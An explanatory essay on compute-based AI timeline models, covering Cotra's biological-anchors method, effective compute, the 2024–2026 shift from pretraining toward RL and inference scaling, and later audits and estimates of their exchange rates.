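# Compute-based AI timeline models after the shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning and inference

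## What do compute-based timeline models assume, and what changed in 2024 and 2025?

A compute-based timeline model forecasts when artificial intelligence will reach some advanced level, such as the ability to do nearly all the work that people do at a computer. The forecaster estimates how much computation a developer would need to train such a system, and how fast the amount that developers can pay for is growing. The forecast date is the year when developers can pay for the required amount. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological-anchors model is the best-known example, and several later models include the same comparison in a simulation of the economy or of AI research.

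Forecasters measure compute in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. The totals are so large that forecasters write them as powers of ten and call a factor of ten an order of magnitude. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimated as of July 2026 that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It also estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold.

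Suppose, for illustration, that the system in question needs 10^29 FLOP, 200 times Grok 4's total. At fivefold growth a year, developers would close that gap about 3.3 years after Grok 4's release in July 2025, in late 2028. If the true requirement is a thousand times higher, the date comes only 4.3 years later. But if growth drops to twofold a year, the 200-fold gap takes 7.6 years to close. Forecasters could therefore accept great uncertainty about the requirement, as long as the growth rate stayed the same.

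### Training, running and effective compute

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. All later training is called post-training. The most important kind here is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks such as math problems or programming jobs and the training program adjusts it based on whether it succeeded. Running the finished model uses inference compute, also called runtime compute in some timeline models. Developers also use experiment compute for research trials separate from their final training runs.

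Better algorithms, data and training techniques let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Researchers often call this gain algorithmic progress, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* is a running collection of estimates of it. Timeline models include it in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in software efficiency since a reference year. If a developer uses 3 times more hardware compute than in the reference year, and software has become 3 times more efficient, effective compute has grown 3 × 3 = 9 times. The new model should perform about as well as one trained with the old software on 9 times the reference year's hardware compute.

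Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made the same calculation with actual growth rates in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025). Spending on training was growing about 2.6 times a year and the FLOP that a dollar buys about 1.35 times, so hardware compute was growing 3.5 times a year. Multiplying that by a yearly software gain of 4.5 times gives about 16 times more effective compute each year. At that pace, the 200-fold gap closes in under two years.

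The software figure is an eyeballed guess. Epoch found that the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy in next-token prediction fell by a factor of about 3 each year. Redwood Research raised that figure because RL training can improve a model's performance on real tasks without improving its next-token accuracy. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, faced the same problem in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) and replaced text prediction with the judgement of a hypothetical expert panel.

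### The assumptions behind the models

Compute-based models differ a good deal in their details, but most of those from before 2025 share three assumptions:

- The largest training run is the main driver of capability. Whoever can afford the most computation in a single run gets the most capable AI of the day.
- Software progress acts as a multiplier on training compute. A better algorithm is worth as much as a correspondingly larger computer, so that effective compute can stand for both.
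- Inference compute is a secondary matter. It sets how many copies of a finished system its owner can run, and has little effect on what each copy can do.

These assumptions fitted the evidence of the time. In a piece written with Google DeepMind's AI Policy Perspectives newsletter, Epoch AI estimated that pretraining made up 90% to 99% of all training compute while the European Union was drafting its AI Act. Larger pretraining runs consistently produced stronger models, and OpenAI had raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. The size of a developer's largest pretraining run captured most of what mattered about its compute.

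### From o1 to GPT-5

In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a "reasoning model" that had learned through RL training to work through a problem at length before answering. It therefore used more compute both in the later stage of training and each time it was run. Epoch AI compared the high-effort setting of o1 with GPT-4o, the model on which OpenAI probably built it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, they scored 50% and 95%. The additional training probably used less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. Epoch AI judged that using the same compute for more pretraining would have changed the scores very little. OpenAI has not confirmed the base model or the amounts of compute, so the comparison depends on Epoch AI's guesses about both.

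Over the same months, reports spread that larger pretraining runs were disappointing the companies that paid for them, and journalists declared scaling dead. Most of the reports attributed this to a shortage of good text. Redwood Research reviewed the reports in May 2025 and thought the public evidence was equally consistent with low returns even where decent text was still available, which would be worse for the timeline models.

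OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it the following April. The company said o3 used ten times as much RL compute as o1. Redwood Research attributed most of the improvement to that increase, because the underlying pretrained models seemed to differ little. It guessed that o3's RL run took about as much chip time as all of GPT-4's pretraining. OpenAI had markedly improved its best model without a much larger pretraining run.

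GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was an attempt to improve a model by scaling up pretraining, the older approach. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the company was "aiming for another 10x jump" and trained the model across several clusters because no single one had enough capacity. OpenAI charged fifteen times as much per input token as it did for GPT-4o, and ten times as much per output token.

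OpenAI published no FLOP figure for GPT-4.5, but outsiders have estimated it in two ways. The first starts from GPT-4's pretraining, which took on the order of 10^25 FLOP, and assumes a tenfold increase, giving roughly 10^26. The second comes from a commenter under the forum post *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead*, who compared GPT-4.5 with DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP each, and put its compute at 100 to 200 times theirs, or 3 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Even the lower estimate makes GPT-4.5 one of the largest pretraining runs of its time.

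GPT-4.5 got a cool reception. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and regarded this as a disaster. Redwood Research thought GPT-4.5 was better than OpenAI's other models in many respects, but not qualitatively better than models that had used far less compute. It suspected that OpenAI had done little effective RL training on GPT-4.5 because the model's size made that inconvenient.

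However, a disappointing product is weak evidence that pretraining had stopped working. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow compared GPT-4.5 with a trend line based on eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months. The models range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but use nearly the same software, so they show how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. Extended from GPT-4 to a model with ten times the compute, the line predicts scores about equal to GPT-4.5's or slightly lower. A trend from one company's models may not hold generally, but the result suggests that pretraining was still producing the gains it always had, and that developers had found cheaper ways to improve models.

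OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Transformer estimated that it would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the old pattern of a hundredfold increase per generation. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), published on 26 September, estimated that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first GPT model to use less than its immediate predecessor. The exact amounts are uncertain, and Epoch AI gave no FLOP total for either model.

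With the new reasoning techniques, a developer could spend roughly a tenth as much on pretraining and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training with the new techniques performs as well as one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training. The tenfold figure is based on limited data and varies with the benchmark.

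OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself and got a still better model. Epoch AI thinks it didn't because RL training at that size needs many trials, each slower and more expensive on a large model, as well as suitable tasks and data that take time to prepare. OpenAI had little time, because Anthropic was ahead in coding and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, though Epoch AI was unsure how much that mattered. This explanation is inferred from outside the company, but it accounts for both the smaller training run and the better product.

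GPT-5 was an extreme case of a broader pattern. Epoch AI noted that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while the training compute of the most compute-intensive models was growing fivefold a year. Both could be true only because the largest runs, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, no longer clearly produced the best models. This is the most direct evidence against treating the largest training run as the main driver of capability. Redwood Research went further and attributed most of the progress of the preceding two years to better algorithms. It thought a new model trained with GPT-4's compute and the latest methods would be not much worse than o3.

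"Training compute" has also become harder to define. A large model can generate training text for a smaller one, or the smaller one can be trained to match its outputs. Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models partly in this way, using Behemoth. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic text took about a quarter of the pretraining budget. Epoch AI's totals exclude such work, so a small final training run may depend on a lot of uncounted computation.

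### Pretraining in 2026

Epoch AI expected the dip to be short. RL compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of total training compute, after which further growth would again require larger training budgets, and GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but there appears to be no public figure for its training compute to check the forecast against, nor for that of the other closed frontier models of 2026. The closest thing to an estimate is for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, who speculated that the model took around 10^27 FLOP. He reasoned from Anthropic's overall supply of compute, so the number is a guess at how much the company could have used.

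Better evidence that pretraining is advancing again came in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a chart in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It shows log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the newest models below 0.8. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reads the chart as showing little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, except for the larger GPT-4.5. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3 and has been steep since.

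OpenAI credits the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. The chart can't show how much each contributed, because log-perplexity falls with better algorithms as well as with more FLOP. The plateau is also in some doubt. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the score, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artifact of measurement.

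### Total compute kept growing

Developers' total compute kept growing fast in 2025, even when the growth of pretraining had paused in most leading models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) tracks this growth for OpenAI, the only frontier developer that has disclosed its capacity over time in terms of electrical power. OpenAI had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Newer chips do more with each watt, so its computing capacity grew faster than its power. Measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same capacity, it rose from about 103,000 to 386,000 and then to 1.7 million.

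Epoch AI's estimates for the different quantities diverge widely:

| Quantity | Growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | about 5 times a year | since 2020 |
| Training compute of most state-of-the-art models, relative to GPT-4 | less than 3 times in all | March 2023 to September 2025 |
| OpenAI's total computing capacity | about 17 times in all | end of 2023 to end of 2025 |
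| OpenAI's yearly spending on R&D compute | from about $5 billion to about $9 billion | 2024 to 2025 |

In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and R&D, which includes training. In 2024 more went to R&D, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that experiments used most of the company's compute that year. Counting experiments, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run was smaller. The spending figures come from press reports of OpenAI's projections and are rough.

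The distinction carried over into a dispute about 2026. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR was confident that faster scaling of training compute was not the cause, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Outsiders cannot easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The finding is also compatible with training compute having grown at its usual rate.

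Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that some of the acceleration may have come from an increase in R&D compute. He uses Greenblatt's formula, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times R&D compute to the power 0.45. Doubling R&D compute alone then speeds progress by a factor of 2^0.45, or about 1.37. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and if Anthropic did so in proportion, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. Tadepalli infers this purchase from Anthropic's incentives, and the size of the correction depends on how much compute the company added.

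## How did the biological-anchors model turn computing power into a date?

Ajeya Cotra built the model in 2020 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. Transformative AI here means AI that raises economic growth from about 3% a year to roughly 30%. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), compares the compute needed to train such a system using 2020 algorithms with the compute a developer could afford in each later year.

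Because nobody could calculate the training requirement from theory, Cotra estimated how much computation went into natural processes that have produced intelligence, such as a human childhood or the whole of animal evolution. Each estimate serves as an anchor, a starting point that she then adjusted for the differences between biology and machine learning.

### The training requirement

For the anchors that she trusted most, Cotra used a formula with three factors:

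training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

- F is the computation that the model does in one subjective second, which is a second of experience at human speed. A fast computer can run through many of them in one second of clock time.
- H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds that the model must go through to get one useful piece of feedback.
- P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of pieces of feedback, or samples, that a model of that size needs.

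Cotra's central estimate for the human brain was 10^15 FLOP per second. She set F ten times higher, at 10^16, to allow for neural networks being less efficient than brains. To estimate the parameter count P from F, she looked at existing networks, which do between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter per input. A transformative model would have to process between one input every ten seconds and ten inputs a second to keep up with human speech, reading and reactions. She settled on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

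Cotra estimated the number of training samples from how data needs had grown with model size in earlier machine learning. She assumed that the number of samples grows as the parameter count raised to the power α, with α about 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about 6.3 times as many samples.

Cotra tried the formula on a smaller problem, a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. A person needs about an hour, so H is 3,600 seconds. She guessed that the model would have to be larger than a bee's brain and smaller than a mouse's, with F at 10^11 and P at 3 × 10^9. With K at 1,700, it needs about 6.5 × 10^10 samples, each an hour long. Training then takes 10^11 × 3,600 × 6.5 × 10^10, or about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. (The report prints 10^11 for P in this calculation, but her answer requires 3 × 10^9.) At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, the run would have cost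 $200 million in 2020. Cotra thought this cost was enough to explain why nobody had trained such a model.

Cotra called horizon length "my biggest source of uncertainty". A language model that predicts the next token gets feedback immediately, so its horizon is about a second. If a model has to spend several months learning a new profession before anyone can tell whether it learns well, each training sample takes millions of times more compute. Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Natural selection had produced that ability in animals whose generations lasted months or years, so she took a horizon of that length as the naive default. But developers might shorten the horizon by having people rate a model's behaviour long before its final consequences were known, or by breaking a long task into short steps of reasoning.

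Real training would mix short and long horizons, and the average depends heavily on the mix. Suppose a share q of the training data has a horizon of one second, the same share of what remains has a horizon ten times longer, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is then 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. Cotra had no evidence that could settle the value of q, so she divided the possible horizons into three bands and treated each as a separate hypothesis.

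### Six anchors and their weights

| Anchor | What it is based on | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | Brain-sized model, median horizon 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-sized computation, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
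| Medium-horizon neural network | Brain-sized model, median horizon about 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | Brain-sized model, median horizon about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | not estimated | 10% |

Summaries of the report differ on how many anchors it has. Its six hypotheses use only four biological quantities, because the three neural-network anchors all start from the brain's computing speed and differ only in horizon length. For the long-horizon anchor, the formula's central values give 10^16 × 3.2 × 10^7 × 6.5 × 10^14, or about 2 × 10^38 FLOP. Cotra's median is 10^38. The two need not match exactly, because she combined whole probability distributions and this calculation uses single values. The gap is larger for the shorter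 horizons.

The lifetime and evolution anchors don't use the formula. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied 10^15 FLOP per second by the billion seconds in 32 years and got 10^24 FLOP. She raised this about a thousandfold, mainly because machine learning needs much more experience than a person does. GPT-3 had already been trained on the equivalent of about 100 human lifetimes. For the evolution anchor, she estimated that nervous systems have existed for about 10^16 seconds and that the animals alive at any moment together do about 10^25 FLOP per second. She got the second figure by assuming 10^21 animals, with the typical one about as complex as a nematode worm and doing 10^4 FLOP per second.

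Cotra also considered that no company had yet trained a transformative model. Training AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing StarCraft, had taken about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. She would have expected some company to have trained a transformative model already if that much compute, or even a good deal more, were enough. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP and lowered the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved its median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

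Cotra set the weights by judgement. She gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon network, or something needing less compute, would be enough, and wrote that she could see how someone else might say a third. She gave the medium-horizon anchor the most weight because she thought shortcuts could plausibly reduce a horizon of months by a factor of 100 to 1,000. She doubted that anyone could soon design a network as compact as the genome, but kept the genome anchor because it might show how little of what a model learns needs very long horizons.

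### What developers could afford

On the supply side, Cotra forecast spending, hardware prices and software progress separately. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the numbers and Cotra's reasons for them.

Cotra expected the most expensive training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion. Spending would then double every two years until about 2040, when a developer might spend $100 billion on compute for one final run. She based this on what the large technology companies could raise. They held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash, and their market value was about ten times that. Judging by the Manhattan and Apollo projects, she capped spending at 1% of the largest national economy's output and assumed the cap would grow with the economy at 3% a year.

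Ajeya Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years after 2025. She also expected better software to halve the training requirement every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. She thought researchers had less room to reduce the requirement when an anchor already implied a low one.

These rates equal yearly multiples of 1.41 for spending, 1.32 for hardware and 1.22 to 1.41 for software. Multiplied together, they mean effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.6 a year.

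A rough calculation shows how the model produces a date. If a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and prices halved every 2.5 years, a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, and $1 billion would buy 4 × 10^26. The medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10^34 FLOP with 2020 software. If software progress also halves the requirement every 2.5 years, the requirement would fall to 7.5 × 10^33 by 2025, about 19 million times what $1 billion would buy. Effective compute grows about 2.5 times a year at these rates, so the gap would close in about 19 years, around 2044. The ceiling on spending would delay that slightly.

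Cotra's model repeats this comparison for every anchor, across each anchor's whole range. With her best-guess inputs, the probability that the necessary compute is affordable is about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. She gave 2050 as her own median, with a wide range around it. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her probabilities for 2036 as 2% under conservative settings, 18% under her best guess and 45% under aggressive settings.

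Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) put the probability of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her median moved from 2050 to 2040. She had adopted a less demanding definition of "transformative", thought it more likely that short-horizon training would be enough, and had seen the field move faster than she expected.

Some of Cotra's hardware assumptions had also been too pessimistic. According to Hadshar, Cotra had based the original forecast on an older Nvidia chip two to three times less powerful than its successor, and on rental prices two to three times what large companies pay. She had also assumed that developers would use a third of their chips' theoretical speed, but they were using about half. After these corrections, a dollar in 2025 bought 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP, nearly ten times what the 2020 assumptions imply. At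 2.5-fold growth a year, a tenfold correction makes the date about two and a half years earlier.

Other forecasters disagreed with Cotra much more about spending than about software. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament whose participants included "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. About 30 of them answered questions that correspond to her inputs. Their median forecast for the cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and they expected spending to double only every 8.4 years after that. With their numbers, Cotra's model gives a median date of about 2090.

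The superforecasters' spending forecast has done badly. A comment on the 2025 post *Takeoff speeds update* cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, cost $400 million to train. If the estimate is right, Cotra's figure for 2025 was at most 2.5 times too high, while the superforecasters' figure for 2024 was probably about ten times too low.

### The audit of 2026

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, compares the forecast growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements. Alexander took the comparison from a 2025 report card on a later model by Tom Davidson. He credits the report card to John Crox and applies most of it to Cotra's model as well. The hardware forecast in the table below is the forecast total divided by the software forecast.

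| Yearly growth | Forecast | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware compute in the largest training runs | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Software efficiency | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute (the product) | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The number 3.6 appears twice in this table with different meanings. In the forecast, it is the growth of effective compute, which already includes software progress. In Epoch AI's figures, it is the growth of hardware compute alone, and software progress multiplies that by another 3.0.

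Alexander found the forecasts of spending and chip prices fairly accurate. Cotra had left out the length of training runs, which also adds to hardware compute, but the large error was in the software forecast.

The forecast of 3.6 times a year is higher than the 2.3 to 2.6 that Cotra's rates after 2025 imply, perhaps because she forecast faster spending growth before 2025. *Takeoff speeds update*, apparently the report card that Alexander means, compares about 2.5 times a year in Davidson's original model with about 12 in Epoch AI's data. The 12 comes from a somewhat higher estimate of hardware growth, 4 to 5 times a year. With either pair of figures, the actual growth rate was several times the forecast.

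The difference compounds over many years. Alexander describes the gap to be closed as twelve orders of magnitude, which is about the gap between GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP and a little above the medium-horizon anchor. If effective compute grows 3.6 times a year, closing that gap takes 21.6 years, which counting from 2020 leads to the early 2040s. At 10.7 times a year, it takes 11.7 years, which leads to the early 2030s.

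Most of those ten years come from software. Correcting only the software figure reduces the time from 21.6 years to about 13, while correcting only the hardware figure reduces it to about 18.

### Why the software forecast was too low

Cotra warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends", and less than for any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, two researchers at OpenAI. They retrained image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 and recorded how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. The best model of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The six data points fit a trend in which the compute required halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement each year.

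She then slowed that rate for two reasons. Researchers could work directly on a narrow benchmark such as image classification, she reasoned, but nobody could measure progress towards a transformative model that didn't exist yet. Such a model might also need advances in several separate skills. This was a reasonable argument in 2020, and she told readers that some of them would prefer to adjust in the other direction. An upward adjustment turned out to be better. If she had used the 1.7 unchanged, the twelve orders of magnitude would have taken about 18 years. Her adjustment therefore accounts for nearly four of the lost years, and the gap between image classifiers and language models accounts for about five more.

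Astral Codex Ten attributes that gap to the difficulty of the task. Later research found that measured software progress can differ by a factor of ten between tasks that are easy for current models and tasks that are hard. By 2019, matching AlexNet was easy, and researchers had already found most of the simple ways to do it with less compute. Much more progress was still possible at the frontier of language modelling.

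In December 2022, Epoch AI published a better estimate, based on historical data, in which the compute requirement halved every nine months. A forecaster who updated the model with this estimate that winter could have corrected most of the error.

The audit provides stronger evidence about the inputs than about the date. Epoch AI's software figure measures how well models predict text and may not apply to the abilities that would transform an economy, which was Cotra's original worry. Alexander also compares her date with current forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can, but Cotra was forecasting a tenfold rise in economic growth, which could come years later. In 2022, superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, but gave growth above 15% a year only a 3.75% chance. Cotra's 2050 date has not been refuted as a forecast of 30% growth.

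### Can one or two inputs decide the answer?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended the method without claiming that it could give a precise date. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, published on Cold Takes, he agrees with most of the weaknesses critics had named but still finds the method useful for narrowing the range of dates. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. Karnofsky's response, *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, argues that much of the criticism attacks assumptions Cotra never made, such as that her compute estimates settle the date when everything else is taken into account.

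This defence works better for the late end of the range than for the early end. If even a rerun of evolution's computation would be affordable within a few generations, it is hard to be confident that transformative AI is centuries away. Cotra had good reasons to think that evolution's total was far more than enough. By her estimate, AlphaStar had used less computation than one second of evolutionary history, and it could already do much more than a jellyfish.

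The model's probabilities for early dates have held up poorly. Alexander notes that it gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as the median forecast in early 2026. Even a reader who used the model as Karnofsky recommends would have thought such dates unlikely.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist thought the bounds themselves came from a single assumption, that Moore's law, the long fall in the price of computation, would continue indefinitely. If it does, every requirement eventually becomes affordable, however absurd the process behind it. He saw the anchors as an elaborate way of presenting that assumption. He also briefly said that the software forecast deserved little trust because it rested on one paper. His complaint was that Cotra "spent time on the wrong things", and he didn't blame her for admitting how little time she had spent on the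 software forecast.

Alexander replies that continued hardware progress is a background assumption like any other, and that the model is still useful because it calculates a date from it. He adds that developers now seem likely to reach the relevant amounts of compute before Moore's law ends. Nostalgebraist therefore chose the wrong input as his main example, but he was right that a complicated model can depend on one or two poorly researched numbers.

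Alexander reports that dropping every anchor except the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result, because the higher and lower anchors roughly cancel out. Even a thousandfold error in the compute requirement would shift the date by only 5.4 years at the forecast growth rate. Changing the anchors' weights substantially still matters, because the lifetime and evolution anchors are thirteen orders of magnitude apart, or more than 23 years of growth at the same rate.

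Which growth rate matters most depends on the values of the others. When Hadshar replaced Cotra's inputs with the superforecasters', spending had the largest effect, followed by hardware prices. Slowing their software forecast from a halving every 1.6 years to one every 2.7 years made little difference, possibly because Cotra had capped the total gain from software under each anchor. The cap would also limit how much earlier a faster software rate could make the date in her own model, so the simple sum of twelve orders of magnitude probably overstates the effect somewhat.

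Cotra used wide probability distributions for the training requirement, but fixed values for how fast chip prices fall and software improves. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the fixed values made the model overconfident, and that both rates should have been distributions that change over time. He also guessed, with two more years of data than Cotra had, that software would progress faster than she assumed.

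In the earlier sum, if hardware compute grows 2.8 times a year and software improves between 1.2 and 3 times a year, the twelve orders of magnitude take between 13 and 23 years. A forecaster who fixes the software rate at 1.3 gets 21.6 years, and that single figure doesn't show that a faster rate could bring the date forward by most of a decade.

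## What do extra RL training and inference compute buy, and how far can each grow?

Developers now spend heavily on RL training and long reasoning as well as pretraining, so a forecaster who keeps Cotra's method needs exchange rates between these kinds of compute. For inference, the rate is how much inference compute must increase to improve a model as much as a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute would. Researchers have estimated several rates, but the estimates are rough, and small differences between them lead to very different forecasts.

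### Inference in place of training

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) is an early measurement of how training compute can substitute for inference compute. Jones trained about 200 models to play the board game Hex using AlphaZero, which learns a game by playing against itself. The program searches through possible continuations before each move, so Jones could vary a finished model's inference compute by changing the size of the search. On a 9 × 9 board, ten times more training compute allowed about 15 times less inference compute at the same playing strength. A hundredfold increase in training compute is therefore worth about 15 × 15 = 225 times more inference compute.

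Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, compared five techniques for Epoch AI, including step-by-step reasoning and generating many answers to pick the best. They expected the rate to depend on the task:

- In most language tasks, 10 to 100 times more inference replaces about 10 times more training.
- In tasks that involve sequential reasoning or split into easier parts, 100 to 1,000 times more inference replaces about 100 times more training.
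- In tasks with cheaply checkable answers, such as programs with automatic tests, 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more inference replaces 1,000 to 10,000 times more training.

Villalobos and Atkinson also repeated the Hex experiment and found that the tradeoff between training and inference compute changes as the players improve. For weak players, ten times more training compute improved play as much as about 40 times more inference compute. Close to perfect play, more training could no longer substitute for inference, because a bigger network couldn't reach that level without more search.

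These estimates predate reasoning models, but a later comparison gives a similar figure. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares how many tokens models use to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. One model needed 111,300 tokens, and a model with a tenth of its training compute needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. (The paper gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, which doesn't match its token counts.) The difference in FLOP is probably smaller, since a model with more training compute usually does more computation per token.

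### Ord's estimate for RL training

*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, October 2025) estimates the corresponding rate for RL training from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One plots the model's score on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, against RL training compute, and the other plots it against inference compute.

OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord could see that both were logarithmic and covered about two orders of magnitude. On the inference chart, 100 times more compute raises the score from about 20% to 80%. On the RL chart, it raises the score only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is about half as steep, so Ord concluded that it takes 10,000 times more RL training to get the same improvement as 100 times more inference.

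He checked this against a chart from the launch of o3, in which the AIME score rises from about 26% to 88% as RL training compute grows by four orders of magnitude. Token counts also fit, since o1, which had a tenth of o3's RL compute, needs about three times as many tokens to match it. Each comparison suggests that matching the gain from a given multiple of inference compute takes roughly the square of that multiple in RL training compute.

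Ord applied the rule to pretraining by treating one GPT generation as a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. He cited Jones and Epoch AI for the claim that about 1,000 times more inference would have the same effect. Under the rule, RL training compute would have to grow by the square of that, or about a millionfold, to produce the same gain.

However, 1,000 is the top of Villalobos and Atkinson's range, and Jones's own result gives 225. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an earlier essay, Ord had read the same two sources as showing that ten times more inference is worth between half an order of magnitude and a full order of magnitude of pretraining. The choice matters a great deal once the number is squared:

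| Estimate used | Inference equal to 100 times more pretraining | RL training equal to 100 times more pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, Hex | about 225 times | about 50,000 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, reasoning tasks | 100 to 1,000 times | 10,000 to 1,000,000 times |
| Ord's earlier range | 100 to 10,000 times | 10,000 to 100,000,000 times |
| Ord, October 2025 | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

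All four rows rely on Ord's squaring rule, which comes from one mathematics competition and one company's models. The inference figures come from a board game and language models from 2023 or earlier. Ord calls the result an educated guess, and the table suggests it is uncertain by a factor of at least 100.

RL training uses compute far less efficiently than pretraining, even by the most favourable figure in the table. This fits Ord's observation that a model gets much less information per FLOP from RL. Extra RL training was still good value for developers because they started with so little of it. Suppose o1's RL training cost 1% as much as its pretraining. Ten times as much RL training would then cost 10% as much as pretraining, raising the total cost by only about 9%. By Ord's rule, this would improve the model as much as tripling its inference compute, which the company would have to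 pay for every time someone used the model.

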